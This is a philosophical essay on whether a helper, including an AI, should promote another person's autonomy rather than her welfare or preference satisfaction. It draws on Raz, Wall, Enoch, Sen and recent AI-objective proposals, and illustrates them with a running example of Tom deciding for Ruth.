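# Promoting another agent's autonomy rather than its utility

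## Welfare, preferences and autonomy as three things to care about

An agent acting for another's sake can try to make the other's life go well, to bring about what the other wants, or to leave the other able to decide what to pursue and to pursue it. Moral philosophers discuss these aims under the headings of well-being, paternalism and autonomy, and welfare economists discuss them under preference and utility. More recently, AI researchers have tried to specify some of them as objectives for a machine. The same act usually serves all three aims, so in ordinary speech the phrase "for her sake" covers them all.

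An example helps distinguish the three. Tom has money to spare, and his friend Ruth has talked for years about studying abroad. He could book the year for her by securing a place at a university in Lisbon, paying the deposit and renting a room. Or he could give her the same money with a list of courses and deadlines, and let her decide whether and where to go. Tom is the helper, the agent (human or artificial) that acts for another's sake, and Ruth is the recipient, the agent for whose sake he acts.

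Suppose Tom books. He can argue that a year in Lisbon will be good for Ruth, and that she wants it, as she has often told him. If she turns out to have doubts, he can say that she would want it if she knew how good the course is. Any of these defences can hold while the others fail. Ruth could accept them all and still complain that the decision was hers to make. Her complaint is about autonomy, or self-government, which means deciding by her own judgment and values, with real alternatives and without anyone dominating or manipulating her. It is also the usual complaint against paternalism, which is interfering with someone for her own good without her consent.

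### What is good for her

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. If Tom gives Ruth a gift, his act may be morally good and good for Ruth without being good for Tom. Philosophers have long disagreed about what welfare consists of. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they fulfil.

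Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment shows how far pleasure and desire can diverge. If a machine gave Ruth every experience of a splendid year in Lisbon while she lay in a laboratory, a hedonist would have to count it as just as good for her as the real year. A desire theorist wouldn't, because Ruth wanted to live in Lisbon and never did.

A helper who aims at welfare has to decide what welfare is, and the recipient may decide differently. If Tom thinks that learning a language improves any life, and Ruth would rather be comfortable, they will disagree about the booking even if he knows every fact about her.

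A list theorist may include autonomy on the list of things that make up welfare, holding that living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is itself good for a person. Concern for Ruth's welfare then gives Tom a reason to leave the choice to her. But autonomy is one good among several, and enough friendship and knowledge in Lisbon could outweigh it. Making autonomy the helper's aim therefore requires more than including it on the list.

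A theory of welfare also doesn't settle what anyone may do to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still accept a strict ban on interfering in their lives, and that on some readings John Stuart Mill came close to doing so. Tom might know better than Ruth what would be good for her and still have no right to book it for her.

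Defenders of autonomy face a difficulty too. Stephen Darwall has suggested that for something to contribute to Ruth's welfare just is for it to be something one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. If he is right, a helper who cares about Ruth aims at her welfare almost by definition, and anyone who aims at her autonomy instead has to explain in what sense he still acts for her sake. The natural reply is that Ruth can sensibly thank Tom for his concern and still complain that he has failed her.

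### What she wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. It belongs to somebody, unlike the impersonal judgment that X is better than Y, and it compares two things, which a wish does not. Tom learns little from hearing that Ruth would like to live in Lisbon, but more from hearing that she prefers this to staying at home with the money in the bank.

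*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) sets out the standard account, on which a preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, even if the person feels no satisfaction. It also doesn't matter who brings that state about. If Ruth prefers having a place in Lisbon to having none, Tom's secret booking satisfies that preference as fully as her own booking would. She may also prefer to do the choosing herself, in which case Tom's booking frustrates that second preference. But someone without that second preference loses nothing, on this measure, when another person decides for her.

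Economists came to treat this thin notion as the measure of how well people fare. According to Chris Heathwood's handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory*, welfare economists had placed ultimate value in states of mind and treated preferences as a sign of it, but their successors dropped the states of mind and took preference satisfaction itself to constitute well-being. His example is John Harsanyi, who in 1977 endorsed a principle of "preference autonomy", by which the final criterion of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. Despite its name, the principle doesn't require Ruth to decide anything. A helper who read her preferences correctly and arranged her whole life to suit them would comply with it fully.

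Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that satisfying people's preferences necessarily makes them better off. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false. Suppose Ruth would rather Tom spent the money on an operation for her brother. If Tom pays for the operation, Ruth gets what she wants, but her brother is the one who benefits. If he books the trip to Lisbon anyway, because it is better for *her*, he promotes her welfare against her express wishes. Hausman and McPherson still treat preferences as evidence of welfare. What people prefer reliably indicates what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, but it may not otherwise.

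Those who think welfare consists in satisfying preferences can answer the problem of false beliefs by changing which preferences count. Fumagalli distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the informed preferences she can form with accurate information and considered judgment. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

Some standard philosophical cases show why actual preferences seem too crude a measure of welfare. An angry adolescent whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and, at that moment, wants to pull the trigger. Hardly anyone thinks that doing so is best for him. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, with no idea what either life would be like. He might well be better off outside. Informed preferences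 can also give odd results. In a case that John Rawls made famous, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. If welfare depends on informed preferences, then counting grass is the best life for her.

Fumagalli defends informed preferences rather than ideal ones. Critics such as Don Loeb and Connie Rosati have argued that a fully informed version of a person would differ so much from who she actually is that the real person might not accept that version's judgments as having any authority. Fumagalli's looser standard allows incomplete information and partly inconsistent preferences, and how much a person has to know can vary with the choice she faces. This is more workable, but someone still has to decide how much information is enough.

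How Tom finds out what Ruth would prefer matters. He can tell her what he knows about the course and then ask her, or he can work out in private what she would say if she knew it, and book accordingly. If he reasons well, both routes lead to the same preference, but Ruth judges for herself only if he asks.

### What a utility function adds

Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained preferences by saying that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and that social scientists should use only rankings. The modern utility function u is instead defined from preferences. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y.

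Numbers that represent only a preference ranking may not be enough to compare a gamble with a certain outcome. Suppose Ruth prefers Lisbon to staying at home, and staying at home to Oslo. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 2.1, 2 and 1. Now suppose Tom could enter her in an exchange scheme that sends people to Lisbon with probability 0.6 and to Oslo with probability 0.4. With 3, 2 and 1, the scheme has an expected value of 2.2, which is higher than the 2 for staying at home. With 2.1, 2 and 1, its expected value is 1.66, which is lower than 2 even though the ranking is the same.

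To advise on risks, the helper needs to know how strongly Ruth prefers one thing to another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure this from preferences among gambles. If Lisbon is given a utility of 1 and Oslo 0, the utility of staying at home is the chance of Lisbon that would make a gamble between the two cities exactly as good to Ruth as staying at home. If that chance is 0.7, home has a utility of 0.7, which is higher than the exchange scheme's 0.6, so Tom shouldn't enter her. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but comparisons between differences in utility are now meaningful.

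All this presupposes that the preferences have a certain shape. They must be transitive: if Ruth preferred Lisbon to home, home to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon, no three numbers could represent her. They must also be complete, so that for any two outcomes she prefers one or is indifferent. (Even that isn't always enough. In 1954 Gérard Debreu described a complete and transitive ranking that no utility function represents.)

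Completeness is the more awkward condition for a helper, because Ruth may not have made up her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several ways this can happen. There may be one answer she would reach with a little reflection, which Tom can in principle discover. She may be able to settle the question in more than one way, with nothing about her so far determining which. Or the alternatives may differ so much that she can't weigh them on a common scale, such as a year abroad and a last year with a dying parent. Where nothing yet determines her answer, Tom has no hidden preference to find, so if he books, he settles the matter himself, however carefully he has studied her.

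Maximising Ruth's utility therefore means satisfying her preferences as far as possible only if they are complete and consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. Where outcomes are uncertain, the function must also reflect her attitude to gambles. Maximising her utility means making her life go well only if her preferences are also a good guide to her own good, and it means giving her pleasure only if pleasure is what she prefers.

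### Care, cooperation and deference

In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a different classification of what an altruist can care about. An altruist can care about another agent's welfare, as defined by the altruist's own idea of a good life. The altruist can care about the other's agency, meaning its ability to achieve the goals it sets for itself. Or the altruist can care about obeying it. Ngo connects welfare with promoting happiness and reducing suffering, agency with honesty and fairness, and obedience with loyalty and respect for authority. He thinks many unresolved tensions in ethics come from treating these attitudes as rivals, when each suits a different kind of recipient.

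On Ngo's account, concern for welfare suits recipients who are much less capable than the helper or who can't decide for themselves, such as animals, infants and people who don't exist yet. Concern for agency suits recipients of comparable capability, such as other adults with plans of their own. Obedience suits recipients who are both much more capable than the helper and trustworthy, such as an effective leader, though Ngo warns that people easily overdo it. Ruth is Tom's equal, so he should care about her agency. Ngo also explains that caring only about her welfare invites conflict because Tom has other concerns besides Ruth, his conception of her welfare may differ from hers, and she can't fully trust his motives. She therefore has reason to be wary of his help even when he is sincere.

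Sorting by capability doesn't fit every case. Future people will presumably be as capable as present ones, and few people would be happy to leave them contented but without any say in their own lives. AI is another difficult case. If a machine far more capable than its users did what they intended, the stronger agent would be deferring to the weaker, contrary to the scheme. Ngo himself calls deference from such an agent unnatural.

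Ngo's "agency" is closer to power than to self-government. Suppose Tom works on Ruth for months until she wants exactly what he wants for her, and then gives her the money and contacts to get it. She is now better able to achieve her goals, but she governs herself less than before because the goals are Tom's. (Ngo noticed a related problem, that a helper could raise agency with little effort by creating agents whose preferences are easy to satisfy.) *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far AI assistants support human agency, uses the term in a similar way, defining agency as a person's capacity to shape her future willfully by acting in her environment. "Willfully" leaves some room for self-government, but the definition doesn't cover how the person came by her will.

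### Autonomy in place of utility

Under the proposal to promote autonomy rather than utility, a helper who acts for a recipient's sake should choose the act that does most for the recipient's autonomy. The helper may use the recipient's utility function as evidence of which act that is, but should not try to maximise it. Under this rule, Tom gives Ruth the money and the list, even if he is fairly sure that she will pick Lisbon. If she then asks him to do the booking, he can, because she made the decision.

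A short version of the idea appeared on an internet forum in 2024 under the phrase "optimizing for agency". In this version, a superintelligent AI gives every intelligent being a domain in which that being gets its way, up to the border of the next being's domain. If someone asks for a burrito, a drone delivers it. If two people want the same field, one to build a house on and the other to keep as a field, they have to negotiate, and the AI may not manipulate either of them because manipulation would reduce agency. The burrito example shows how easily promoting autonomy can be confused with obedience or preference satisfaction, since a good servant with no interest in autonomy would also deliver food on request.

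Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a far more careful version. Their machine acts to sustain people's power to attain a wide range of possible goals, giving extra weight to those who have little power. It has a model of how people would behave if they had various goals, but it neither knows nor forms beliefs about what they actually want. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with assistance games, in which the machine starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it through interaction. That design needs a true utility function to learn, but the paper cites arguments that human goals change and that observers can't identify them. In Tom's place, their machine would consider how many different plans the money would let Ruth carry out, not whether she prefers Lisbon. Heitzig and Potham call it a "working hypothesis" that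 such a helper would be useful as well as safe.

The proposal raises three questions. The first is what autonomy is. It is evidently more than the ability to reach one's goals, and defining it as "self-government" requires a theory that can tell a manipulated choice from a free one. The second question is whether a helper should maximise autonomy at all. The 2024 version acknowledges that sleep and death both reduce a person's agency, so a strict maximiser might allow neither. The suggested remedy is to let people give up agency voluntarily, which already departs from maximising. Ngo avoids some of this problem by giving priority to preserving existing agency over enhancing it. The third question is whether anyone can specify autonomy exactly enough for a helper, especially an artificial one, to act on it. Heitzig and Potham deliberately use only what a machine can robustly infer from the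 structure of its world: the possible states, the available actions, and the probabilities that connect them. Ruth complained that Tom had made her decision for her, and it is not obvious that a description in those terms can represent that complaint.

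## What autonomy consists in

When Ruth complains that Tom made her decision for her, she assumes that some decisions are hers and others aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains the difference simply: autonomous people act on desires and considerations that belong to their authentic selves, not ones simply imposed on them from outside. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own, and about whether having the right desires is enough if circumstances or other people leave that person little to decide.

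Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, points out that a theory of autonomy can require too much, denying people authority over decisions that others ought to respect, or too little, giving that authority to harmful choices that don't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates basic autonomy, the minimal status that protects a person from unchecked paternalism, from autonomy as an ideal. On any plausible theory, most adults must have basic autonomy, but perhaps nobody fully achieves the ideal, so a helper who waited for people to reach it before letting them decide for themselves might never do so.

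### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed hierarchical accounts, which start from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be rid of that desire. On Frankfurt's version, a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. The reluctant smoker therefore doesn't smoke autonomously, though a smoker who is content with his desire does. Dworkin's version is similar, but he treats autonomy as a feature of a person's life more than of single acts. Neither version disqualifies a desire because of its object.

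These accounts can explain a pair of cases from David Enoch's (2017) article on hypothetical consent. Two patients refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may override either of them, but he is sure that overriding the Christian Scientist is worse, and he calls it "an assault on the self". The hierarchy explains the difference, because she wants to have her desire and to act on it, whereas he would gladly lose his fear. The strength of their desires can't explain it, because both may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion. Rationality can't either, since Enoch stipulates that neither would refuse if fully rational. Nor can their feelings afterwards, because the Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy to have survived.

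"Identifying" with a desire is harder to define than the example suggests. If it means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, even an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous with respect to some traits that are plainly their own, such as sarcasm that a man has disapproved of all his life. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that endorsement theories have trouble with what she calls "authentic alienation" and need to distinguish two forms of endorsement. Sarah Buss has objected to the emphasis on reflection, because something done on a whim can express what a person cares about better than something she has examined at length.

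Manipulation raises a more serious difficulty. If Tom manipulates Ruth thoroughly enough to make her want what he wants for her, she will also want to want it, and he will have produced that higher-order desire too. Requiring a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level, and there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt later tried to end the regress by requiring the agent to commit decisively to a desire. Enoch doubts that this works, and a patient manipulator could presumably produce the commitment as well.

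### How the desire came about

John Christman and Alfred Mele proposed historical accounts, in which a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to be as she is. Under Christman's 1991 test, roughly, a desire is autonomous only if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she attended to it at the time. Her reflection must also be free of distorting influences. If Ruth had seen Tom's campaign for what it was, she would presumably have resisted it, so her new desire isn't autonomous even though she now embraces it.

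The orphan who trained as a monk from early childhood is harder for this account. His teachers shaped both his wish to stay in the monastery and his attitude to their teaching, and he would thank them if he learned how they had formed him. A defender of the historical account can reply that the training stunted the reflection he would need to judge it. But nobody chooses her own first values, and a child of tolerant parents in a large city might be just as grateful for her upbringing. The defender therefore needs a standard other than the person's own approval for telling education from indoctrination.

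In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch proposes that a preference is non-autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it, whatever the person would think of her past. He developed this criterion for adaptive preferences, which people form by fitting their wants to what is available. Suppose two women have no wish to be doctors. One lost interest because the medical schools in her country turned women away, the other because the nearest school lay beyond a mountain range she couldn't cross. Their present attitudes might be identical, yet on this criterion only the woman whom the schools excluded seems to have a non-autonomous preference. That will seem right to someone who thinks of autonomy as protection against other people, but someone who thinks of it as control over one's life may wonder why a natural obstacle doesn't make a preference non-autonomous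 too.

### The pit and the island

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated a person's circumstances as part of autonomy. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The abilities are those needed to form and carry out plans, and independence is freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz used two imaginary cases to show what an adequate range of options requires.

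In one, a man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food and water to survive. He can decide whether to eat now or later, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear, but very little else. In the other, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she has no chance to think about anything except escaping.

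Neither the man nor the woman leads an autonomous life, although both may have sound minds and no other person is interfering with them. The man could make a thousand choices a day, but none would make much difference to his life. The woman's choices all serve the single end of survival, and a wrong one may kill her. Raz concluded that an adequate range of options must include some with long-term consequences, some trivial ones and a fair spread in between, and that the options must differ in kind. Ruth would have less of a choice between thirty nearly identical courses than between a course in Lisbon and a job at home.

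The pit case also counts against theories that autonomy requires only a sound mind and freedom from interference. The philosopher Steven Wall develops this point in *Autonomy and Options*, where he stipulates that nobody pushed or tricked the man into the pit. If bad luck alone can deprive someone of control over his life, a theory of autonomy has to consider what options he has, however he lost the others.

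To answer the objection that the man lacks autonomy only because he can't get what he wants, Wall imagines a more fortunate person who has few or no significant options but leads exactly the life he wants. If he had faced a choice, he would have got whatever he chose because he chose it, but he never has any control over what he gets. His life fits his values, but he hasn't shaped it. *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch 2022) similarly describes an autonomous life as one shaped by the person's own values *and* choices. A helper who foresaw and supplied everything Ruth wanted would put her in the position of Wall's fortunate man.

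Raz admitted that it was enormously difficult to say how much control is enough, but he suggested a test. He held that people have innate drives to move about, stimulate their senses, use their imagination and affection, and occupy their minds. An adequate range of options lets them exercise all these capacities throughout their lives, and also lets them decline to develop any of them. Wall replies that an Old Order Amish community could pass this test, even though it presumably doesn't offer its members an adequate range. A fuller list of drives might exclude such a community, but a list of general human needs would still be little help in working out what a particular person needs to live on her own terms.

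### Which options, and how many

Wall argues that a helper who cares about autonomy shouldn't always try to increase the robustness of the recipient's options, though that would be the simplest advice. Robustness is his name for a single score that combines the number and variety of options. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone has found a way to calculate it. Economists have proposed formal rankings of option sets.

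One reason is that people direct their lives partly by closing off options. If Ruth marries, she gives up some options, but the commitment may make her more in charge of her life. A helper who maximized her options at every moment would have to obstruct the wedding. But some commitments close off too much. John Stuart Mill considered Mormon polygamy a form of slavery, even though he assumed that the women entered it freely. Joel Feinberg used the example to distinguish autonomous living from an autonomously chosen life. If Mill's assumption was right, the women had chosen their lives autonomously but were no longer living autonomously. Wall adopts autonomous living as his standard, so on his view autonomy itself limits how much future choice people can give up.

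Temptation is another reason that offering an option may lower autonomy even though it raises robustness. Ulysses is better off not hearing the sirens, whose song overwhelms the judgment of anyone who hears it. Weaker, ordinary temptations can also draw people away from plans that they would prefer, on reflection, to keep. Wall doesn't conclude that helpers should remove every temptation, because people also have an interest in revising their plans, and a tempting alternative may show them that the old plan was a poor one. A helper may not know in advance whether an option will draw someone away from a good plan or help them see that the plan was poor, and the helper's own view of the plan will influence the guess.

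Another approach lists basic options that everyone should have, such as choices about work, intimate relationships, political activity and the expression of opinions. Wall objects that such a list leaves out what people have already done with their lives. His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm that market pressures then drive out of business. The man may still have plenty of occupations to choose from, but he can no longer carry on the life he chose. Wall calls an option vital if someone must have it to live her chosen life. If Ruth has spent ten years learning Portuguese, losing Lisbon may reduce her autonomy more than losing thirty other cities. A helper who counted cities without knowing her history would miss this.

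For similar reasons, Wall thinks it is a mistake to aim only for an *adequate* set of options. Someone who already has enough options may still gain from another that engages him, and a set that is adequate for most people may leave out an option that is vital to a particular person.

Raz and Wall also disagree about bad options. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good, and that it does not require morally unacceptable options. Wall answers with Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and Gauguin has no claim on anyone to make it possible, but painting is so central to his life that his autonomy may still depend on having the option. A person can also exercise autonomy by deliberately turning down something worthless. In the chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), Enoch also finds Raz's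 claims here too strong. A helper who removes every option he considers bad may therefore reduce the recipient's autonomy even when he is right about the options.

### Standing with other people

Autonomy may also depend on who removed an option. Wall imagines a driver who avoids a parking space because a stranger has told him that his car would probably get damaged there. The driver takes this for a threat, then learns that it was a warning about building work overhead. Wall thinks the difference between a threat and a warning matters very little to the driver's range of options when the threat comes from a stranger. He thinks it matters much more when the threat comes from a spouse or an employer, whose interference also detracts from the options that remain.

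Relational accounts give other people a larger role. Marina Oshana, Paul Benson and Natalie Stoljar have argued in different ways that autonomy depends not only on a sound process of reflection but can also depend on a person's social position or her regard for herself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count recognition by others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, along with a person's capacities and her exercise of them. They treat money, information and legal protection as necessary conditions for autonomy rather than parts of it. On that view, Tom's money makes it possible for Ruth to choose her course autonomously, while his treating her as fit to make the choice is part of her autonomy.

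Thomas Hill's 1973 example of the deferential wife shows the appeal of these accounts. She is happy to serve her husband, tends not to form interests and values of her own, and gives them less weight than his when she does. She may endorse her deference wholeheartedly, without anyone having manipulated her into it. She then seems autonomous on a hierarchical account, and perhaps on a historical one too. Benson can explain what she lacks, because he thinks autonomy requires trusting one's own judgment enough to take responsibility for one's decisions.

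The hard case for relational accounts is someone who knowingly gives up her independence. Imagine a lawyer who, after years of thought, joins a strict convent and vows to obey her superior for life. If autonomy requires freedom from other people's commands, she loses it when she takes the vow. Critics object that a theory with this result reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a theory can include a few values without becoming partisan, provided that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept them. By Feinberg's distinction, the nun's life can be autonomously chosen without being lived autonomously, and saying so doesn't imply that anyone should get her out of the convent.

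Raz's account may be closer to these views than readers usually assume. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, thinks readers have paid too little attention to the independence condition, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes the whole account as deeply relational.

### Having the say and living by one's commitments

Enoch adds a distinction that cuts across all these accounts, between two autonomy interests he calls sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty is the interest in having the last say on matters that are one's own to decide, and non-alienation is the interest in living by one's own deep commitments. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner, even after he insists that it's his body and his life. She violates his sovereignty, but hardly any deep commitment, since the story of his life isn't about salt. Giving the conscious Christian Scientist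 a transfusion against her will violates both interests.

The distinction affects what a helper may infer from a guess about the recipient's wishes. Suppose both patients arrive unconscious, and the doctors know that each would refuse treatment if awake. Enoch sees no serious problem in treating the man who fears needles, because he isn't making a decision for them to override and his fear isn't a deep part of who he is. Treating the Christian Scientist is still a problem, because her refusal would express a deep commitment. A hypothetical refusal can therefore matter to non-alienation, but it can't replace an actual decision where sovereignty is at stake. If the daughter argued that her father would have declined the salt after carefully reviewing the medical evidence, she would be missing his point. The same goes for Tom when he works out in private what a well-informed Ruth would choose.

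Sovereignty and non-alienation sometimes conflict. Enoch considers a deeply committed Christian Scientist who, when he faces death, gives in and asks for a transfusion. Sovereignty favours giving it to him, and non-alienation favours withholding it. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it, but he admits that the reason may have nothing to do with autonomy, since the man also has very good reasons to go on living.

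Enoch's example of a composer avoids that complication. Her score contains what looks like a mistake. If she isn't there to ask, someone who corrects it may arguably be respecting her sovereignty, because the score doesn't match what she meant to write. If she is there and insists that the note is right, a correction might still serve her deeper musical commitments, but nobody could plausibly claim that it respected her sovereignty. Enoch leaves open whether one of the two interests is more basic. Sovereignty might matter only because people who decide for themselves usually live by their commitments, or it might matter independently.

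A person can have the right to decide without using her own judgment. Ruth, for example, might keep the right to refuse but approve whatever Tom proposes. People sensibly defer to doctors and accountants, but according to the Freedom Center at the University of Arizona, Wall argues in a book that too much deference on what matters most to them is incompatible with autonomy. Wall also argues that it can be better to decide for oneself even when deferring would lead to a better outcome. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), autonomy-centred theories value the opportunity to guide one's actions by critical reflection, which is more than acting on one's own desires.

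### Four targets for a helper

A helper who wants to promote autonomy could therefore aim at any of four things. He could widen the recipient's range of options, and Raz's cases show that their weight and variety matter as well as their number. He could increase her power to reach her goals, which is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls freedom, the ability to make one's desires effective, as distinct from the independence and authenticity of the desires themselves. He could improve her deliberation by giving her information, time to think and protection from manipulation, the aim that hierarchical and historical accounts support most. Or he could protect her authority to decide, which Enoch calls sovereignty.

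A single act can increase one of these and reduce another. Suppose Ruth's aunt has left her money for a year of study. Tom administers the fund, which would pay for any of forty courses. Ruth wants to become a translator, but she has been choosing between the courses by the photographs in their brochures and is about to miss the deadlines. Without asking her, Tom restricts the fund to the five courses with the best record of training translators.

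Her range of options has shrunk from forty to five. Her deliberation improves, because she now reads all five syllabuses and talks to former students. Her power to reach her current goal also increases, since she applies in time and to better courses. But if she discovers in the spring that she would rather study marine biology, none of the five will help her, so a measure that counted all the goals she *might* have could show a loss of power. Tom has also reduced her authority by deciding for her which courses she could consider. If Ruth had asked him for the shortlist and remained free to reject it, she could have read the same five syllabuses and kept her authority.

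## Where preference satisfaction and autonomy come apart

Tom's shortlist helped Ruth because he knew more than she did about training translators. Suppose she has since narrowed the five courses to two. One would suit her and is worth 10 to her on a scale that represents her preferences, while the other is worth only 2. She can't yet tell which is which, and finding out would take a tedious week of reading reports and phoning former students.

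If Tom chooses for Ruth and picks the right course with probability p, her expected utility is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 8p + 2. If Ruth chooses for herself, she picks the wrong course 5% of the time and the effort of choosing lowers her utility by 2, so her expected utility is (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × 2) − 2 = 7.6. The two are equal when p is 0.7. Below that, Ruth is better off choosing for herself. Above it, a helper who maximises her utility will decide for her. A helper who values her deciding may still leave the choice to her, even when p is 1 and doing so lowers her expected utility by 2.4.

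The threshold depends on the invented numbers. If Ruth enjoyed the week of research, there would be no effort to deduct, and Tom would have to be right more than 95% of the time. But unless she never makes a mistake, some level of accuracy on Tom's part will always be enough. In this calculation her choosing is valuable only as a way to get her onto the right course, and Tom can remove that value by getting better at predicting her.

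The philosopher T. M. Scanlon called this the instrumental value of choice, and his example was ordering one's own meal in a restaurant. He thought choices could be valuable in other ways. A man who buys his wife an anniversary present wants it to express his feelings for her, and a better present picked by an expert wouldn't do that. People may also feel demeaned when others make decisions that adults normally make for themselves, because it suggests they aren't competent. Both reasons for letting people choose remain even if others get better at predicting what they want.

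If Tom knows which course is right, he can tell Ruth, and she can choose it in a minute and get nearly the full 10. So a reliable helper whose advice is welcome can usually leave the recipient the decision without sacrificing much of her utility. The harder cases are those where the recipient never gets to decide, no longer can, or has rejected the advice.

### Sen's four categories

The economist Amartya Sen supplied a vocabulary for these cases in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). He viewed people both as beings whose lives can go well or badly and as agents with their own goals, and he held that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. Ruth's goals include her brother's recovery, for example, and she might pursue it even if doing so made her own life worse. Under each perspective, Sen distinguished what a person achieves from what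 she is free to achieve, which gives four categories.

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | How well Ruth's life actually goes | How far her goals, whatever they are, actually come about |
| **Freedom** | Her opportunity to live well | Her opportunity to advance her goals |

Preference satisfaction falls under agency achievement because it includes Ruth's wishes for her brother and doesn't require her to act on them. When her preferences reliably indicate what is good for her, satisfying them also promotes well-being achievement.

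Autonomy is closest to agency freedom, but the two differ. Sen recognised that freedom includes effective power as well as control. If other people reliably bring about whatever Ruth would choose, she has a kind of power over the result, even though she never makes the choice. Autonomy requires her to make at least some choices herself and to have goals that are her own.

### The contented servant

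Imagine a servant, Clara, whose master is a perfect benefactor. He decides where she lives, what work she does and whom she visits, and he always chooses what she would have chosen. She is happy and doesn't want to decide these things herself. In the earlier calculation, p would be 1 for every decision in her life.

A utilitarian has good reasons to distrust any real household of this sort. Servants who follow orders without complaint may only prefer obedience to punishment. A real master could also die or turn cruel, and Clara would be in trouble because she has had no practice at running her life. But these are all ways her preferences might go unsatisfied, and the example rules them out. Nobody is threatening her, and her master will outlive her and never change.

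On a preference-satisfaction view, Clara has then lost nothing. Wall's fortunate man, who gets exactly the life he wants without having any significant options, is in a similar position, except that Clara's options depend on another person's permission. The philosopher Lawrence Haworth described a slave's life as having at best a closed domain, in which whatever is not permitted is prohibited. Clara's domain is closed in this sense because she must ask her master's permission, even if he never refuses.

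Clara does have effective power, since her master would bring about whatever she chose. If agency freedom means no more than that, she has it in full, and a defender of autonomy has to object to her lack of control instead. That seems to be the right objection, but it may not persuade anyone who doesn't already care about control. It is hard to imagine having no wish to run one's own life, and readers who feel sorry for Clara may be imagining how *they* would feel in her place. The example is better at showing that the two aims differ than at showing which one a helper should adopt.

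### Predicting what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with a more realistic case. S, a 26-year-old woman, has severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

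In many countries, people who decide for a patient like S are supposed to use substituted judgement, deciding as she would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should therefore choose it. Better prediction can help only with the factual question.

Families are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

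Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In a set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. A helper can therefore match a family's accuracy without knowing anything about the patient's values.

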